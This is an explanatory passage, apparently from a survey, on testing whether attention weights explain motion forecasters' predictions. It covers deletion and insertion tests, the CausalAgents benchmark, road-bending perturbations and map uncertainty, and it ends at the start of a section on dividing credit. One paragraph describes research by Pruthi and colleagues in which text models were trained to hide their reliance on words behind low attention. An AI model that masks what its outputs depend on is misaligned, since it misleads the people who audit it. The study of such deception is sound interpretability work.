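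To test whether attention weights identify the cause of a reaction, the researchers built a synthetic dataset in which that cause is always known. Three to ten agents start on a circle with a 6-metre radius and walk towards the centre. If two are about to come within 1.2 metres of each other, the slower one stops until the faster one has passed. Whenever an agent stood still to let a neighbour pass, they checked whether that neighbour had the highest weight. It did in 71% of cases. The figure was 48% for SR-LSTM and 39% for AgentFormer, two other forecasters with attention between agents. A random guess would be right half the time with three agents and one time in nine with ten.

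SMEMO's weights therefore contain information about who affected whom. But the 71% measures agreement with the rule that generated the data, and a model can learn something else. A baseline that received no information about other agents learned to predict that slower walkers would slow down near the centre, which is often correct. If SMEMO partly relied on the same shortcut, its weights could still point to the right neighbour even when the forecast did not depend on that neighbour. The answer key used by Marchetti and colleagues shares this problem with the human-made ones that Jacovi and Goldberg rejected.

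A removal test in one synthetic episode gives better evidence of dependence than an attention map does. When the fastest of three agents was removed, the model predicted that the second-fastest would walk on without stopping and that the slowest would still wait. When only one agent was left, the model predicted no waiting.

### The dispute about text models

Language researchers had argued over the same question a few years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer to classify texts and answer questions about them. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they removed the word. With recurrent encoders, the attention weights generally agreed only weakly with these measures. For many texts, they also found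 very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that the original weights therefore can't be *the* reason for the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased selected attention weights in text classifiers by setting them to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and counted how many erasures it took to change the predicted class. A good explanation should rank the decisive words near the top, so that few erasures are needed. Attention was some guide to importance, but erasing weights in order of attention often took more erasures than following an order based on gradients.

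In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped attention weights inside a finished model, although those weights had been trained together with the rest of the network. They instead trained complete alternative models to match the original's predictions with different attention, which proved harder. They also proposed first retraining the model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On some datasets this barely reduced accuracy, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions there. Finally, they argued that a prediction can have several plausible explanations, but a faithful explanation has to describe how the model actually made it.

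*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) had already found a similar problem in methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The classifier stopped working, but the maps from some methods hardly changed because those methods mostly picked out edges in the image. Maps that barely depend on the trained parameters can't explain what the classifier has learned.

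Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text models to put very little attention on chosen words, such as gendered pronouns, while still using them to make predictions. In these models, low attention on a word did not show that the model ignored it.

### Which arguments apply to forecasters

In their 2019 study of text models, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of word importance when a recurrent encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer. Agreement was better when the encoder processed each word separately. Forecasters differ from these text models in important ways, but they also mix information between tokens. The findings therefore suggest that weights in an early layer, where a token still stands for one car, should be a better guide to what a forecast depends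 on than weights in a late layer, but this needs testing.

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace and accept that attention is only a proxy for an explanation, but they argue that attention on a road graph can capture explicit interactions between agents and lanes. A road graph, unlike a recurrent text encoder, ties each initial token to a physical object. But XHGP has two graph layers, and after the first one a vehicle's vector also contains information from its neighbours. Even a perfectly traced weight would show only where information came from. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) makes this point about PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives road users as separate tokens. A weight in that model measures how strongly information from an object enters the output token, not the object's causal effect on that output.

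The argument from alternative weights depends more on the text setting. A classifier that chooses between two classes can give the same answer over a wide range of internal values, so many different weights may lead to the same answer. A forecast consists of positions and probabilities, which usually move at least slightly when the weights change, so whether alternatives exist depends on how much movement is tolerated. With a tolerance of 2 metres, as in the XHGP measurements, there may be many, particularly where the residual connection supplies most of the token. A forecaster also has weights in many layers and heads, so there is no single set to replace.

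For the same reason, erasing attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did, is a weak test here. If an engineer sets the weight from the focal car to a cyclist to zero in one layer, information about the cyclist can still reach the forecast through another layer, a lane token or a nearby car. To test whether the forecast depends on the cyclist, the engineer has to remove the cyclist from the input.

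Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with equal weights also suits trajectory forecasting. Demmler and colleagues' model lost very little average accuracy without direct connections between agents, and hiding every other agent from XHGP raised its minADE over five paths only from 1.27 to 1.38 metres. In many scenes, then, the other agents hardly affect the forecast, so no ranking of their importance can be much better than another. A test of attention needs to include enough scenes where other agents do affect the forecast.

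If an engineer applied the randomisation check to the decoder, replacing every parameter with a random number, the forecasts would become nonsense but the encoder's attention plot would stay exactly the same, because the encoder computes its weights before the decoder runs. The plot can show how the encoder combined information about the scene, but it contains no information about how the decoder used the result. Gradient-weighted attention would change, since the gradient passes through the decoder.

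Pruthi and colleagues' result matters when developers train attention weights to look sensible. A forecasting model might learn to put high weights on the agents that people consider important while information about other agents still reaches the forecast by another route.

### A deletion and insertion test

To test a forecaster's attention weights, researchers can rank the agents in a scene by attention, remove them one by one in that order, and record how quickly the forecast changes. If the ranking reflects what the forecast depends on, the first few removals should cause most of the change.

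The engineer first decides which part of the forecast the ranking should explain. For a misranked forecast, such as the left turn that received a probability of 0.05, the natural choice is the probability of the manoeuvre. Adding up the probabilities of all the modes that turn left is safer than following one mode, because the network may split the turn between two modes when an agent is deleted. For a speed error, the endpoint of one path, measured in metres along the lane, is more useful. The engineer then has to identify the same path before and after each deletion. This is easier in a model like MTR, where every mode query starts from a typical endpoint, than in a model where mode 3 may be a left turn in one run and a slow straight path in the next.

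The change in the forecast's error can also be measured, but it can miss a car's influence. Deleting a car may move a path by 3 metres and leave the error unchanged, if the path was 1.5 metres too far ahead before and is 1.5 metres too far behind afterwards. Measuring influence therefore requires comparing the new forecast with the model's original forecast instead of the recording. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for driving models that turn images into paths. It compares the average path before and after, and warns against taking the minimum over several predicted paths, as minADE does, because one path may land close to the original by chance and hide a change in all the others. Averaging is a problem for a forecaster with distinct modes, however, since the mean of a left turn and a straight path is a route that nobody drives.

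A forecasting model produces so many attention maps that one of them will probably match the deletion results by luck. The engineer should therefore choose the layer, the heads and the way of combining them on one set of scenes, then score that choice on another. For a single mode, the obvious candidate is the decoder weights from that mode's own query, if the model has them. If the model normalises agent and map weights separately, the engineer should also rank agents and map elements separately.

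Removing an agent requires deleting it from the input before the model builds its tokens, or masking its token in every layer. Filling its features with zeros leaves it in the scene, and if the scene is centred on the focal car, a position of zero places the agent on top of that car. Even proper removal can change which other tokens the model attends to. MTR's encoder attends to the 16 nearest neighbours of each token, so when one of them is removed, the seventeenth takes its place, and the measured change includes the effect of that replacement.

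Let $A$ be the set of $n$ agents other than the focal one, and let $y(S)$ be the chosen output when only the agents in $S$ are present. For an order $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the deletion score is the average change from the original output:

$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big|\, y(A \setminus \{a_1, \dots, a_m\}) - y(A) \,\big|$$

Insertion runs the other way. It starts with the focal agent and the map, adds the other agents in the same order, and averages the distance that remains to the original output:

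$$I = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \big|\, y(\{a_1, \dots, a_m\}) - y(A) \,\big|$$

A good order has a high $D$ and a low $I$. Many papers plot the output itself instead of its change, in which case a low deletion score is better.

In an invented scene, a pedestrian is 8 metres from the focal car, a lead car is 15 metres away and a parked car is 30 metres away. The model outputs the probability that the focal car stops. This is 0.20 with the focal car alone, 0.30 with only the lead car added, 0.70 with only the pedestrian added and 0.80 with both. Adding the parked car changes none of these values. The lead car gets the most attention, followed by the pedestrian and then the parked car.

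| Order | Change after 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Deletion score | Gap after 1, 2 and 3 insertions | Insertion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.17 |
| Nearest first | 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.03 |
| Random (average of all six orders) | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.20, 0 | 0.20 |

Ranking agents by attention gives a deletion score of 0.43, only slightly above the 0.40 average for a random order and below the 0.57 for ranking them by distance. Without these comparisons, 0.43 can look respectable because deleting the two top-ranked agents changes the probability by 0.60.

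Deletion and insertion can disagree, which is a reason to run both. If two pedestrians cross side by side, deleting one may not change the forecast, since the other still makes the car stop. Insertion shows the effect when the first pedestrian is added. But insertion starts from a nearly empty road, and a car waiting there for no visible reason may be unlike anything in the training data.

The computation is modest for offline work but far too slow for a runtime warning. A scene with 30 other agents needs at most 60 runs for one order, and 20 random orders add about 1,200 more, many of which can run in parallel.

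### Why nearest-first is the baseline to beat

A random ranking of road users is too easy to beat, because nearby road users restrict a car's movement more than distant ones do, and any ranking that loosely follows distance will do better than chance. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues recall that plots for SCOUT, an earlier graph-based forecaster, highlighted the nearest road users in four carefully selected scenes. The plots included both learned attention and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Such plots may be faithful to the model, but an engineer could have drawn them without access to it.

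The architecture also pushes attention towards nearby agents. Demmler and colleagues' model, XHGP, MTR and HPTR all limit direct attention by distance, so an attention ranking partly reproduces the distance ranking even before training.

Attention is most useful when it ranks agents differently than distance does. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) report in *PlanT* that their transformer planner can focus on the most relevant object in a scene even when that object is far away. If a forecaster could do the same, ranking agents by attention would work better than ranking them by distance in scenes where, say, a distant ambulance matters more than a parked car alongside. The two rankings also differ when HPTR gives a high weight to a car far behind the focal agent, and deleting that car would show which ranking was right.

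Straight-line distance is a crude rule because an oncoming lorry 40 metres away may matter more than a cyclist 5 metres behind. Ranking by the time until two road users would be closest, if both kept their current speed and direction, would account for this. An attention map that does better than distance but worse than this ranking adds little for an engineer, who can calculate the time from the same tracks that the forecaster receives.

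To check whether the attention order reflects what the model learned or only its design, the engineer can repeat the test with the order taken from a copy of the model with random parameters. The forecasts still come from the trained model. If the random copy's order scores as well as the trained model's, the success came from the neighbour limits and the position encoding. For raw encoder attention weights, the engineer has to randomise the encoder, because randomising only the decoder doesn't change those weights.

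### Results so far

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have run this full test on a motion forecaster, comparing attention with random and nearest-first orders and with randomised parameters, though one may exist because the literature is large and scattered. The 2023 XHGP measurements come closest for a forecaster, but they used one threshold and no baseline order.

In a neighbouring field, *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) ran deletion tests on models that process point-cloud video, a sequence of three-dimensional scans. It measured how much of the model's output remained after deletion, so lower scores are better.

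| Method | Deletion score |
| --- | --- |
| The publication's own method, best version | 0.179 |
| Removing one region at a time | 0.233 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.282 |
| Raw attention | 0.542 |
| Attention rollout | 0.649 |

Raw attention did much worse than Integrated Gradients or removing one region at a time, and rollout did worse still. Part of the gap comes from the test, because a deletion score favours methods that work by deletion. Integrated Gradients doesn't work that way, though, and it also clearly beat attention. Masking random points (0.853) and optimising a soft mask (0.634) also change the input, but both scored worse than raw attention. Attention did identify points that mattered more than average, since deleting points in random order left the prediction almost intact.

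Random order also exposed a fault in the insertion test. Adding points back at random scored 0.920, where a perfect score would be close to 1, because a thin scatter of points is enough to show the shape of the whole scene. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* therefore relies mainly on deletion. A forecaster's input contains dozens of agents instead of a dense cloud of points, and the one pedestrian who makes the car stop has no near-duplicates. Neither the 0.542 nor the 0.920 can replace a measurement on a forecaster, where deleting agents in random order may already do considerable damage.

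## What happens to a forecast when road users or lanes are removed?

Researchers have deleted road users from tens of thousands of recorded scenes to see how forecasts change. They have also edited the map, on a smaller scale. The measured changes in the forecasts are easy to misread.

### The CausalAgents benchmark

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CausalAgents, a benchmark built from the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The focal agent is always the self-driving car, because its cameras and lidar recorded the scene. Human labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked as causal every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. All other agents are non-causal.

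Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counts as causal if at least one of them marked it. The instructions also told labellers to include an agent when in doubt. Roelofs and colleagues chose these rules because they mainly wanted to delete agents that don't matter. Labelling a parked car as causal by mistake does little harm, but missing a pedestrian who made the self-driving car stop would spoil the test. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, though 24% were marked by only one.

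Even under these rules, only 13% of the agents in a scene are causal on average. They are on average 28.4 metres from the car, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents, so ranking agents from nearest to farthest would already find some of them. Cyclists are the most likely to be causal. Vehicles are less likely because many are parked, and pedestrians are the least likely, perhaps because so many stay on the pavement.

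Roelofs and colleagues then made four edited versions of the scenes, deleting:

- all causal agents
- all non-causal agents
- a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents
- all static agents, meaning those that move less than 0.1 metres, whatever their label

To delete an agent, they marked its measurements as invalid at every time step and checked that each model then ignored the rest of its data. If the labels are right, the car would have driven the same path without the non-causal agents, and a robust forecast should stay the same too. Their main measure is the average absolute change in minADE over the $n$ scenes:

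$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, \text{minADE}_i^{\text{edited}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}} \,\big|$$

They tested six models: versions of MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Wayformer, some trained to forecast only the self-driving car and others trained on all agents. Deleting all non-causal agents changed minADE by 25 to 38% of its original value, or 0.07 to 0.23 metres. The version of MultiPath++ trained only on the self-driving car, which started with an average minADE of 0.376 metres, gave these results:

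| Deleted agents | Average minADE afterwards | Average absolute change | Change relative to the original | Scenes in which minADE improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All causal | 0.425 m | 0.153 m | 41% | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 38% | 43.0% |
| Equal number of non-causal | 0.378 m | 0.062 m | 16% | 49.6% |
| All static | 0.387 m | 0.094 m | 25% | 51.0% |

The models distinguish causal from non-causal agents to some extent. Averaged over all six models, deleting the causal agents changed minADE by 0.145 metres, and deleting the same number of non-causal agents changed it by 0.051 metres. But there are so many non-causal agents that deleting all of them changed it by 0.131 metres, nearly as much as deleting the causal ones.

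An attention plot would give little warning that removing many low-weight road users together could change the forecast. Suppose forty parked cars each have a weight of 0.01. None of them stands out, but together they receive 0.4 of the attention, and we can't tell even from that total what the forecast will be when all forty are removed.

### Why averages hide the changes

Removing every non-causal agent raised MultiPath++'s average minADE by only 0.019 metres. The average absolute change was seven times as large, at 0.141 metres, because improvements in some scenes offset most of the increase in error in others. Together, the two figures imply that the scenes that got worse added about 0.080 metres to the average, while those that got better subtracted about 0.061.

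Even the absolute change is an average over very different scenes. In most scenes, minADE changed by no more than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by more than 1 metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one such scene, Scene Transformer predicted the car's right turn from the full input, but none of its six predicted paths turned right after the non-causal agents were removed.

Like minADE itself, the measure does not use the mode probabilities. Mean average precision, which does use them, fell for all six models when Roelofs and colleagues deleted the non-causal agents. For MultiPath++, it dropped from 0.554 to 0.524.

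The strangest result in the table is that MultiPath++ did better in 42.7% of scenes when the causal agents were removed. Its forecasts are scored against a recording of what the car did while those agents were present. If a pedestrian made the car stop, a model that had learned this should predict that the car drives on once the pedestrian is removed, and its score should get worse.

Part of the explanation is that the 42.7% includes improvements of any size. If a model barely reacted to the deletion, tiny random changes would make the forecast look better in about half the scenes. This can't be the full explanation, because the averages in the table imply a mean improvement of about 12 centimetres in the scenes that improved. The labels may also be too broad for the forecast. They cover 20 seconds, but each test example lasts only 9.1 seconds, so a pedestrian who mattered near the end of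 the recording is still labelled a causal agent in an example taken from the beginning. The model may also have used a relevant agent badly, for instance by overestimating how long the car would wait for a pedestrian.

### Four candidate causes

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four reasons why irrelevant agents affect the forecasts, and they have some evidence for each.

A model may have overfitted, learning accidental patterns from its training data, such as a link between the number of cars in a distant car park and the path the self-driving car took. To test this, the researchers trained MultiPath++ for a million steps, although it had begun to overfit at 210,000. The overtrained model was more sensitive to the deletions. In one scene, its top forecast slowed down for no reason after the deletions left the road emptier. For the version trained on all agents, the relative change fell from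 37% with a tenth of the training set to 25% with the full set. This fits the overfitting explanation, although a larger training set also contains more scenes with few agents.

The forecasts may have changed because the models were trained on few roads this empty. All the models became more sensitive as the share of deleted agents grew. When Roelofs and colleagues retrained the all-agent MultiPath++ while randomly dropping static agents with a probability of 0.1, the average absolute change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the minADE on unedited scenes also improved. The gain could come from training on sparser scenes or from less overfitting, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

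All the models received a detailed map, but they may also have used stationary vehicles to work out where the road was. After the deletions, some forecasts broke the rules of the road. In one scene, Scene Transformer predicted an implausibly wide right turn, possibly because the stationary cross traffic had marked the edge of the drivable area. The same deletion also helped the model predict that the car would drive forward, which it had failed to do with a non-causal agent in front. These scenes were picked because their forecasts changed so much, so they show that deletions can have these effects, but not how often.

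An attention plot can't show whether the model treats a parked car as an obstacle or as a kerb, because the weight on the car could be high in either case.

Many forecasters learn during training how to allocate their six paths. They may cover six manoeuvres in one scene and the same manoeuvre at several speeds in another. Some of the largest failures occurred when a deletion changed this allocation so that no path covered the true manoeuvre any longer. The minADE then jumps to the distance of the nearest remaining path, so a modest change inside the model can change the score by several metres.

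Wayformer was the least sensitive to distant irrelevant agents, while the Scene Transformer models tended to be more sensitive to them. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the coordinate systems explain this difference. Scene Transformer uses one set of coordinates for the whole scene, which gives distant agents large values, whereas Wayformer centres the scene on the focal agent.

### Labelled one at a time, removed as a group

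Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the labels don't justify the test, because the labellers judged agents individually but the benchmark deletes all the agents labelled non-causal together. Several agents can matter as a group even if each is irrelevant alone.

In an example from the labelling instructions, the self-driving car waits behind a queue of five cars, and labellers had to mark only the car directly in front as causal. The other four are non-causal unless someone marked them for another reason. Deleting those four gives the car in front an open road. In reality it would soon drive off and the self-driving car would follow, but the benchmark still scores the forecast against a recording in which everyone waits. A model that correctly predicts the movement would therefore look too sensitive to the removal of non-causal cars.

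The queue also illustrates their other complaint, that the labels miss indirect effects. An elderly pedestrian may make a second pedestrian step aside into the focal agent's way. Without the elderly pedestrian, the focal agent would have kept walking at the same speed, even though the two never came near each other.

To measure such effects, Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator of pedestrians who avoid collisions. A simulator can run the same scene with and without an agent, which nobody can do on a real street. The true effect of agent $i$ is the average distance between the focal agent's two simulated paths:

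$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y - y_{-i} \rVert$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the path with agent $i$ removed. In their simulations, the focal agent often changed its behaviour when more than two non-causal neighbours disappeared together. This supports the objection to group removal, at least for simulated crowds.

Rahimi and colleagues then removed one agent at a time from the input of six forecasters and compared the change in each forecast with the true effect. The average error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal agents, whose true effect was below 0.02 in the simulator's units. It was between 0.33 and 0.72 for agents with a direct effect, and between 0.35 and 0.72 for agents with an indirect effect. They conclude that recent models already handle the removal of single non-causal agents fairly well, and that underestimating the effects of causal agents is the more serious problem.

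The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A model that ignored all its neighbours would have an error below 0.02 on the non-causal agents, lower than any of the six models achieved, so a small error there doesn't show that a model can identify which agents matter. Similarly, Roelofs and colleagues noticed that Wayformer's predicted paths changed least of all the models' after a deletion, whether the deleted agents were causal or non-causal.

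The simulated crowds are also very different from traffic. A typical scene had 13 pedestrians in an open space without roads, and on average only 1.3 of them were non-causal, whereas about 87% of agents in the Waymo scenes are non-causal. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the limited field of view they gave each pedestrian may have produced unnatural paths.

Group effects may account for some of the 25 to 38% reported in CausalAgents, but they don't explain a MultiPath++ forecast that turned right in the middle of a straight road. Deleting an equal number of non-causal agents is less exposed to the objection because it removes far fewer agents together. It changed minADE by 8 to 16%, depending on the model. That is probably the safer estimate of how much irrelevant agents affect these forecasts, although group effects could still distort it if the random selection happened to include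 the cars in a queue.

### When the edited scene is unfamiliar

Even with perfect labels, deleting an agent from the input doesn't remove its effect on other road users. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk, removing her leaves a car that is braking for no visible reason. Few training scenes look like that, and a neural network's output can be unpredictable when the input is unlike its training data.

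Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that the car will stop, and this falls to 0.3 when an engineer deletes the pedestrian. Part of the drop may be due to the strangeness of the edited scene rather than the loss of the pedestrian, and the two runs alone can't separate these effects. The engineer learns how the model responds to the edited scene, but can be less sure why it predicted a stop in the original.

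This problem grows with the size of the edit. Removing one of thirty agents usually leaves an ordinary scene, but removing 87% of them at a busy junction does not. An engineer can roughly gauge the problem by deleting other agents of the same type at a similar distance. If removing almost any pedestrian lowers the probability of stopping by 0.3, the 0.5 drop is much weaker evidence of this particular pedestrian's influence.

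A smaller edit often works better than removing a road user. The engineer can move the pedestrian back onto the pavement, or give her the track of another recorded pedestrian who stayed there, which keeps the number of agents normal. In their survey, *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) describe natural perturbations as ones that respect the physics of a real vehicle and resemble normal driving. They also warn that after a large change to an agent's history, it is hard to know whether the model is fragile or the scene now means something else. For example, the forecast for a car should change if its history is edited to show it braking sharply.

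Developers could also delete agents at random during training, as Roelofs and colleagues did, to prepare the model for sparse scenes. But a drop probability of 0.1 is too low to prepare it for scenes that have lost most of their agents. And if the vehicle on the road runs a model without this training, tests of the retrained model don't explain the vehicle's forecasts.

### Removal results from 2026

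Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the removal test with the CausalAgents labels on MTR and on EDA, another attention-based forecaster. The study's title refers to a separate analysis of individual agents with Shapley values. For the unmodified models, the average absolute change in minADE, relative to its original value, was:

| Model | Non-causal agents deleted | Causal agents deleted |
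| --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

The difference between the 12.7% and the 25 to 38% from 2022 doesn't show that forecasters have become more robust, because the models are different and Jost and colleagues used only 20% of the Waymo dataset to save computation. They also averaged over five training seeds, and the causal figure for MTR varied across them with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points.

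The percentages are also relative to different baseline errors. MTR and EDA had minADEs of about 0.67 and 0.65 metres on the validation data, while the 2022 models ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 metres on the self-driving car. A change of 0.1 metres is 40% of 0.25 but 15% of 0.67, so a less accurate model can look more robust even when its error changes by the same number of metres.

Comparing the two kinds of deletion within each study avoids the problem with denominators. Deleting causal agents had almost five times the effect of deleting non-causal ones for MTR, and more than four times for EDA. In the 2022 study, the two effects were nearly equal. The change may reflect real progress, but the training data and the models changed together, so the cause is unclear. Running the old and new models on the same scenes, after the same training, would identify the cause.

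A forecast should change when the pedestrian who blocks the car disappears, so the high figures for causal agents aren't a fault in themselves. But an engineer can't tell from them whether the forecast changed in the right direction, because the scene was recorded only with the pedestrian present.

### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, left the agents in the scene and changed the road. They turn each scene so that the focal car drives along the $x$ axis, then move every point $(s_x, s_y)$ of the map sideways:

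$$(s_x,\; s_y) \;\to\; \big(s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b)\big), \qquad f(u) = 0 \text{ for } u < 0$$

With $b$ set to 5 metres, the road stays as it was up to 5 metres ahead of the car and bends from there on. They use three shapes for $f$: a single turn, two turns in opposite directions, and a ripple, for which

$$f(u) = \gamma_1 \big(1 - \cos(2\pi\gamma_2 u)\big), \qquad u \ge 0$$

In the illustration, $\gamma_1$ is 6 and $\gamma_2$ is 0.017, so the road swings out by up to 12 metres and comes back over about 59 metres. The tracks of other vehicles shift with the road, which keeps them in their lanes. The focal car's past track lies before the bend and stays straight, so the map and the surrounding traffic are the forecaster's only sources of information about the bend.

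A bend is a fair test only if a car could drive it. Bahari and colleagues therefore limit the speed to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $\mu = 0.7$ is the friction between tyre and road, $g$ is gravity and $R$ is the smallest radius on the bent road. For a radius of 20 metres this gives 11.7 metres per second, or about 42 km/h. If the recorded car was faster, they slow its history down.

The study tested three neural forecasters, trained on the first Argoverse dataset, and a rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane within a vehicle's steering limits. For each scene and model, it searched for the bend that put the largest share of predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point left the drivable area.

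| Model | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 66% for LaneGCN means that in two thirds of the scenes, the search found at least one drivable bend that LaneGCN failed to follow. It is not the share of all bends on which LaneGCN leaves the road. In these worst cases, an average of 23% of its predicted points were off the road. The rule-based model's perfect score confirms that the bends were drivable and that the map contained enough information to stay on them.

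The neural models had looked almost perfect on the original roads. They made few off-road forecasts there, and more than 90% of those came from errors in the dataset's drivable-area maps. On a mostly straight road, a model can stay in its lane by extending the car's past motion, so its score doesn't show whether it used the lane data.

LaneGCN and WIMP both use attention to process the road, but lane attention wouldn't reveal whether the predicted path follows the lane's shape. An attention plot could highlight the right piece of a curved lane while the predicted path ran straight off it. Bending the lane and checking whether the path bends with it tests this directly.

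Bent roads can also be unfamiliar to a forecaster. To address this, Bahari and colleagues searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resembled the generated scenes, and found real roads on which the forecaster also failed. They also trained LaneGCN for ten more epochs on a mixture of original and bent scenes. This reduced the share of scenes with an off-road forecast by 30% and the share of off-road points by 40%, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. Lack of training on bent roads therefore explains part of the failure, but the model still failed on most of the scenes where it had failed before.

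### Deleting and shifting lanes

There are fewer figures for deleting lanes than for deleting road users. Of the 17 studies that Hagenus and colleagues reviewed, four changed the map, using methods that included bending the road, leaving the map out and making changes too small for a person to notice. The XHGP measurements from 2023 are still among the most useful. Hiding half of the lanes raised that model's error far more than hiding every other agent did, so on average its forecasts depended more on lanes than on other road users, although discussions of explanations have mostly focused on road users.

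An average like that doesn't show which lane mattered. If a left turn got a probability of only 0.05, an engineer could investigate by deleting the connecting lane that leads left. If the probability falls to nearly zero, the model needed that lane to predict the turn at all, and something else caused the low probability. If it stays at 0.05, the car's history or the movement of other traffic may have been enough for the model to predict the turn. Deleting the lane that leads straight on is just as informative, because the competing path may have received a higher probability only because that lane was there.

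Lanes are harder to delete cleanly than cars because the map usually describes the same strip of road several times, with a centreline, boundaries and edges. *LANet* (2025) notes that most forecasters rely mainly on centrelines, and adds lane boundaries and road edges to the input. In such a model, if only the centreline is deleted, the two boundaries still show where the lane is, so the forecast may not change even if the lane mattered. To remove the lane, the engineer has to delete everything that describes it. In a model that keeps only the nearest pieces of map, other pieces then replace the deleted ones, as happens with agents in MTR.

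Shifting a lane is a smaller edit than removing it, and it shows how much the forecast depends on the lane. Suppose an engineer moves a lane 1 metre to the left. If the end of the predicted path moves 0.8 metres, the model largely follows the lane. If it moves 0.1 metres, the path comes mostly from the car's own motion. The attention weight on the lane might be the same in both cases. But if the car isn't moved too, it will be 1 metre to the right of the lane's centre, which the model could treat as the start of a lane change. Bahari and colleagues avoided this by moving the traffic along with the road.

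### When the map itself is wrong

All these tests treat the map as correct until the researcher edits it. Many developers are now replacing maps prepared in advance, which are expensive to keep up to date, with maps that the vehicle generates from its own sensors as it drives. These maps can be wrong because a parked lorry can hide a lane from the cameras and distant road edges come out blurred. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) notes that forecasters typically treat the map as certain even when they express the movement of agents as probabilities. If the map wrongly shows a sharp turn, a forecaster that follows lanes well will predict the turn with confidence.

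Here the forecaster follows a wrong map too closely, whereas in the failure that Bahari and colleagues found, forecasters had a correct map and didn't follow it closely enough. Strong dependence on lanes is therefore good only if the map is correct. Lane attention can't show whether it is, since a high weight on a lane that doesn't exist looks just like a high weight on a real one.

One response is to tell the forecaster how uncertain each part of the map is. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, studied when this helps, using nuScenes and maps generated from camera images. They sorted the scenes by how much the vehicle's turning changed:

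$$\Delta\theta = |\theta_1 - \theta_2|$$

where $\theta_1$ is the vehicle's rotation over the past two seconds and $\theta_2$ its rotation over the next two. A value near zero means that the vehicle kept going straight or continued a steady turn.

About 52% of the scenes fell into the lowest range of motion change. In these scenes, an existing method of adding map uncertainty raised the minADE from 0.347 to 0.349 metres, a difference too small to matter in practice. The method reduced the error when the vehicle's motion changed more, for instance from straight driving into a curve. This pattern makes sense because past motion is already a good guide in steady driving, so the forecast gains little from knowing how reliable the map is. At the start of a curve, past motion is misleading, and the forecast has to rely on the map to anticipate the turn.

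Zhang and colleagues used this to build a forecaster that produces one set of paths with the uncertainty information and one without, then computes weights to combine them. An engineer can use those weights to judge roughly when map uncertainty is useful, but not which lane a forecast depends on. Comparing the two original methods doesn't show which lane matters either, because they are separately trained models rather than one model with an edited input.

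This pattern also affects lane tests. If half the scenes contain steady driving, an average over all of them will understate the map's importance where a vehicle has to turn. Reporting the scenes with a large $\Delta\theta$ separately avoids this problem. Selecting those scenes requires the recorded future, so it works for offline analysis but not while the vehicle is driving.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives the forecaster information about two kinds of map uncertainty, positional (where an element is) and semantic (what kind of element it is). In plotted scenes with unclear lanes and an incomplete map, the forecasts became reasonable with this information. Selected scenes are weak evidence, but the distinction helps trace failures. A misplaced lane boundary could shift a forecast path sideways, while a road edge mistaken for a lane divider could result in a path that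 crosses it.

*GContextFormer* (2025) argues that models which rely too heavily on map cues can break down abruptly, and presents a forecaster that needs no detailed map, partly to handle new and rebuilt roads. Such a model can't follow a lane that exists only on the map. But when a straight road begins to curve, it has to infer the curve from how vehicles move. If the road ahead is empty, its input may not show the curve until the focal car starts to turn.

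## How much does each road user contribute to a forecast's accuracy?

When two pedestrians cross side by side in front of a car, removing either one from the input may leave the forecast unchanged. Suppose the forecast's error is 1.0 metre with either or both pedestrians in the input, and 2.0 metres with neither. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though removing both adds a metre of error.

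### Dividing the credit

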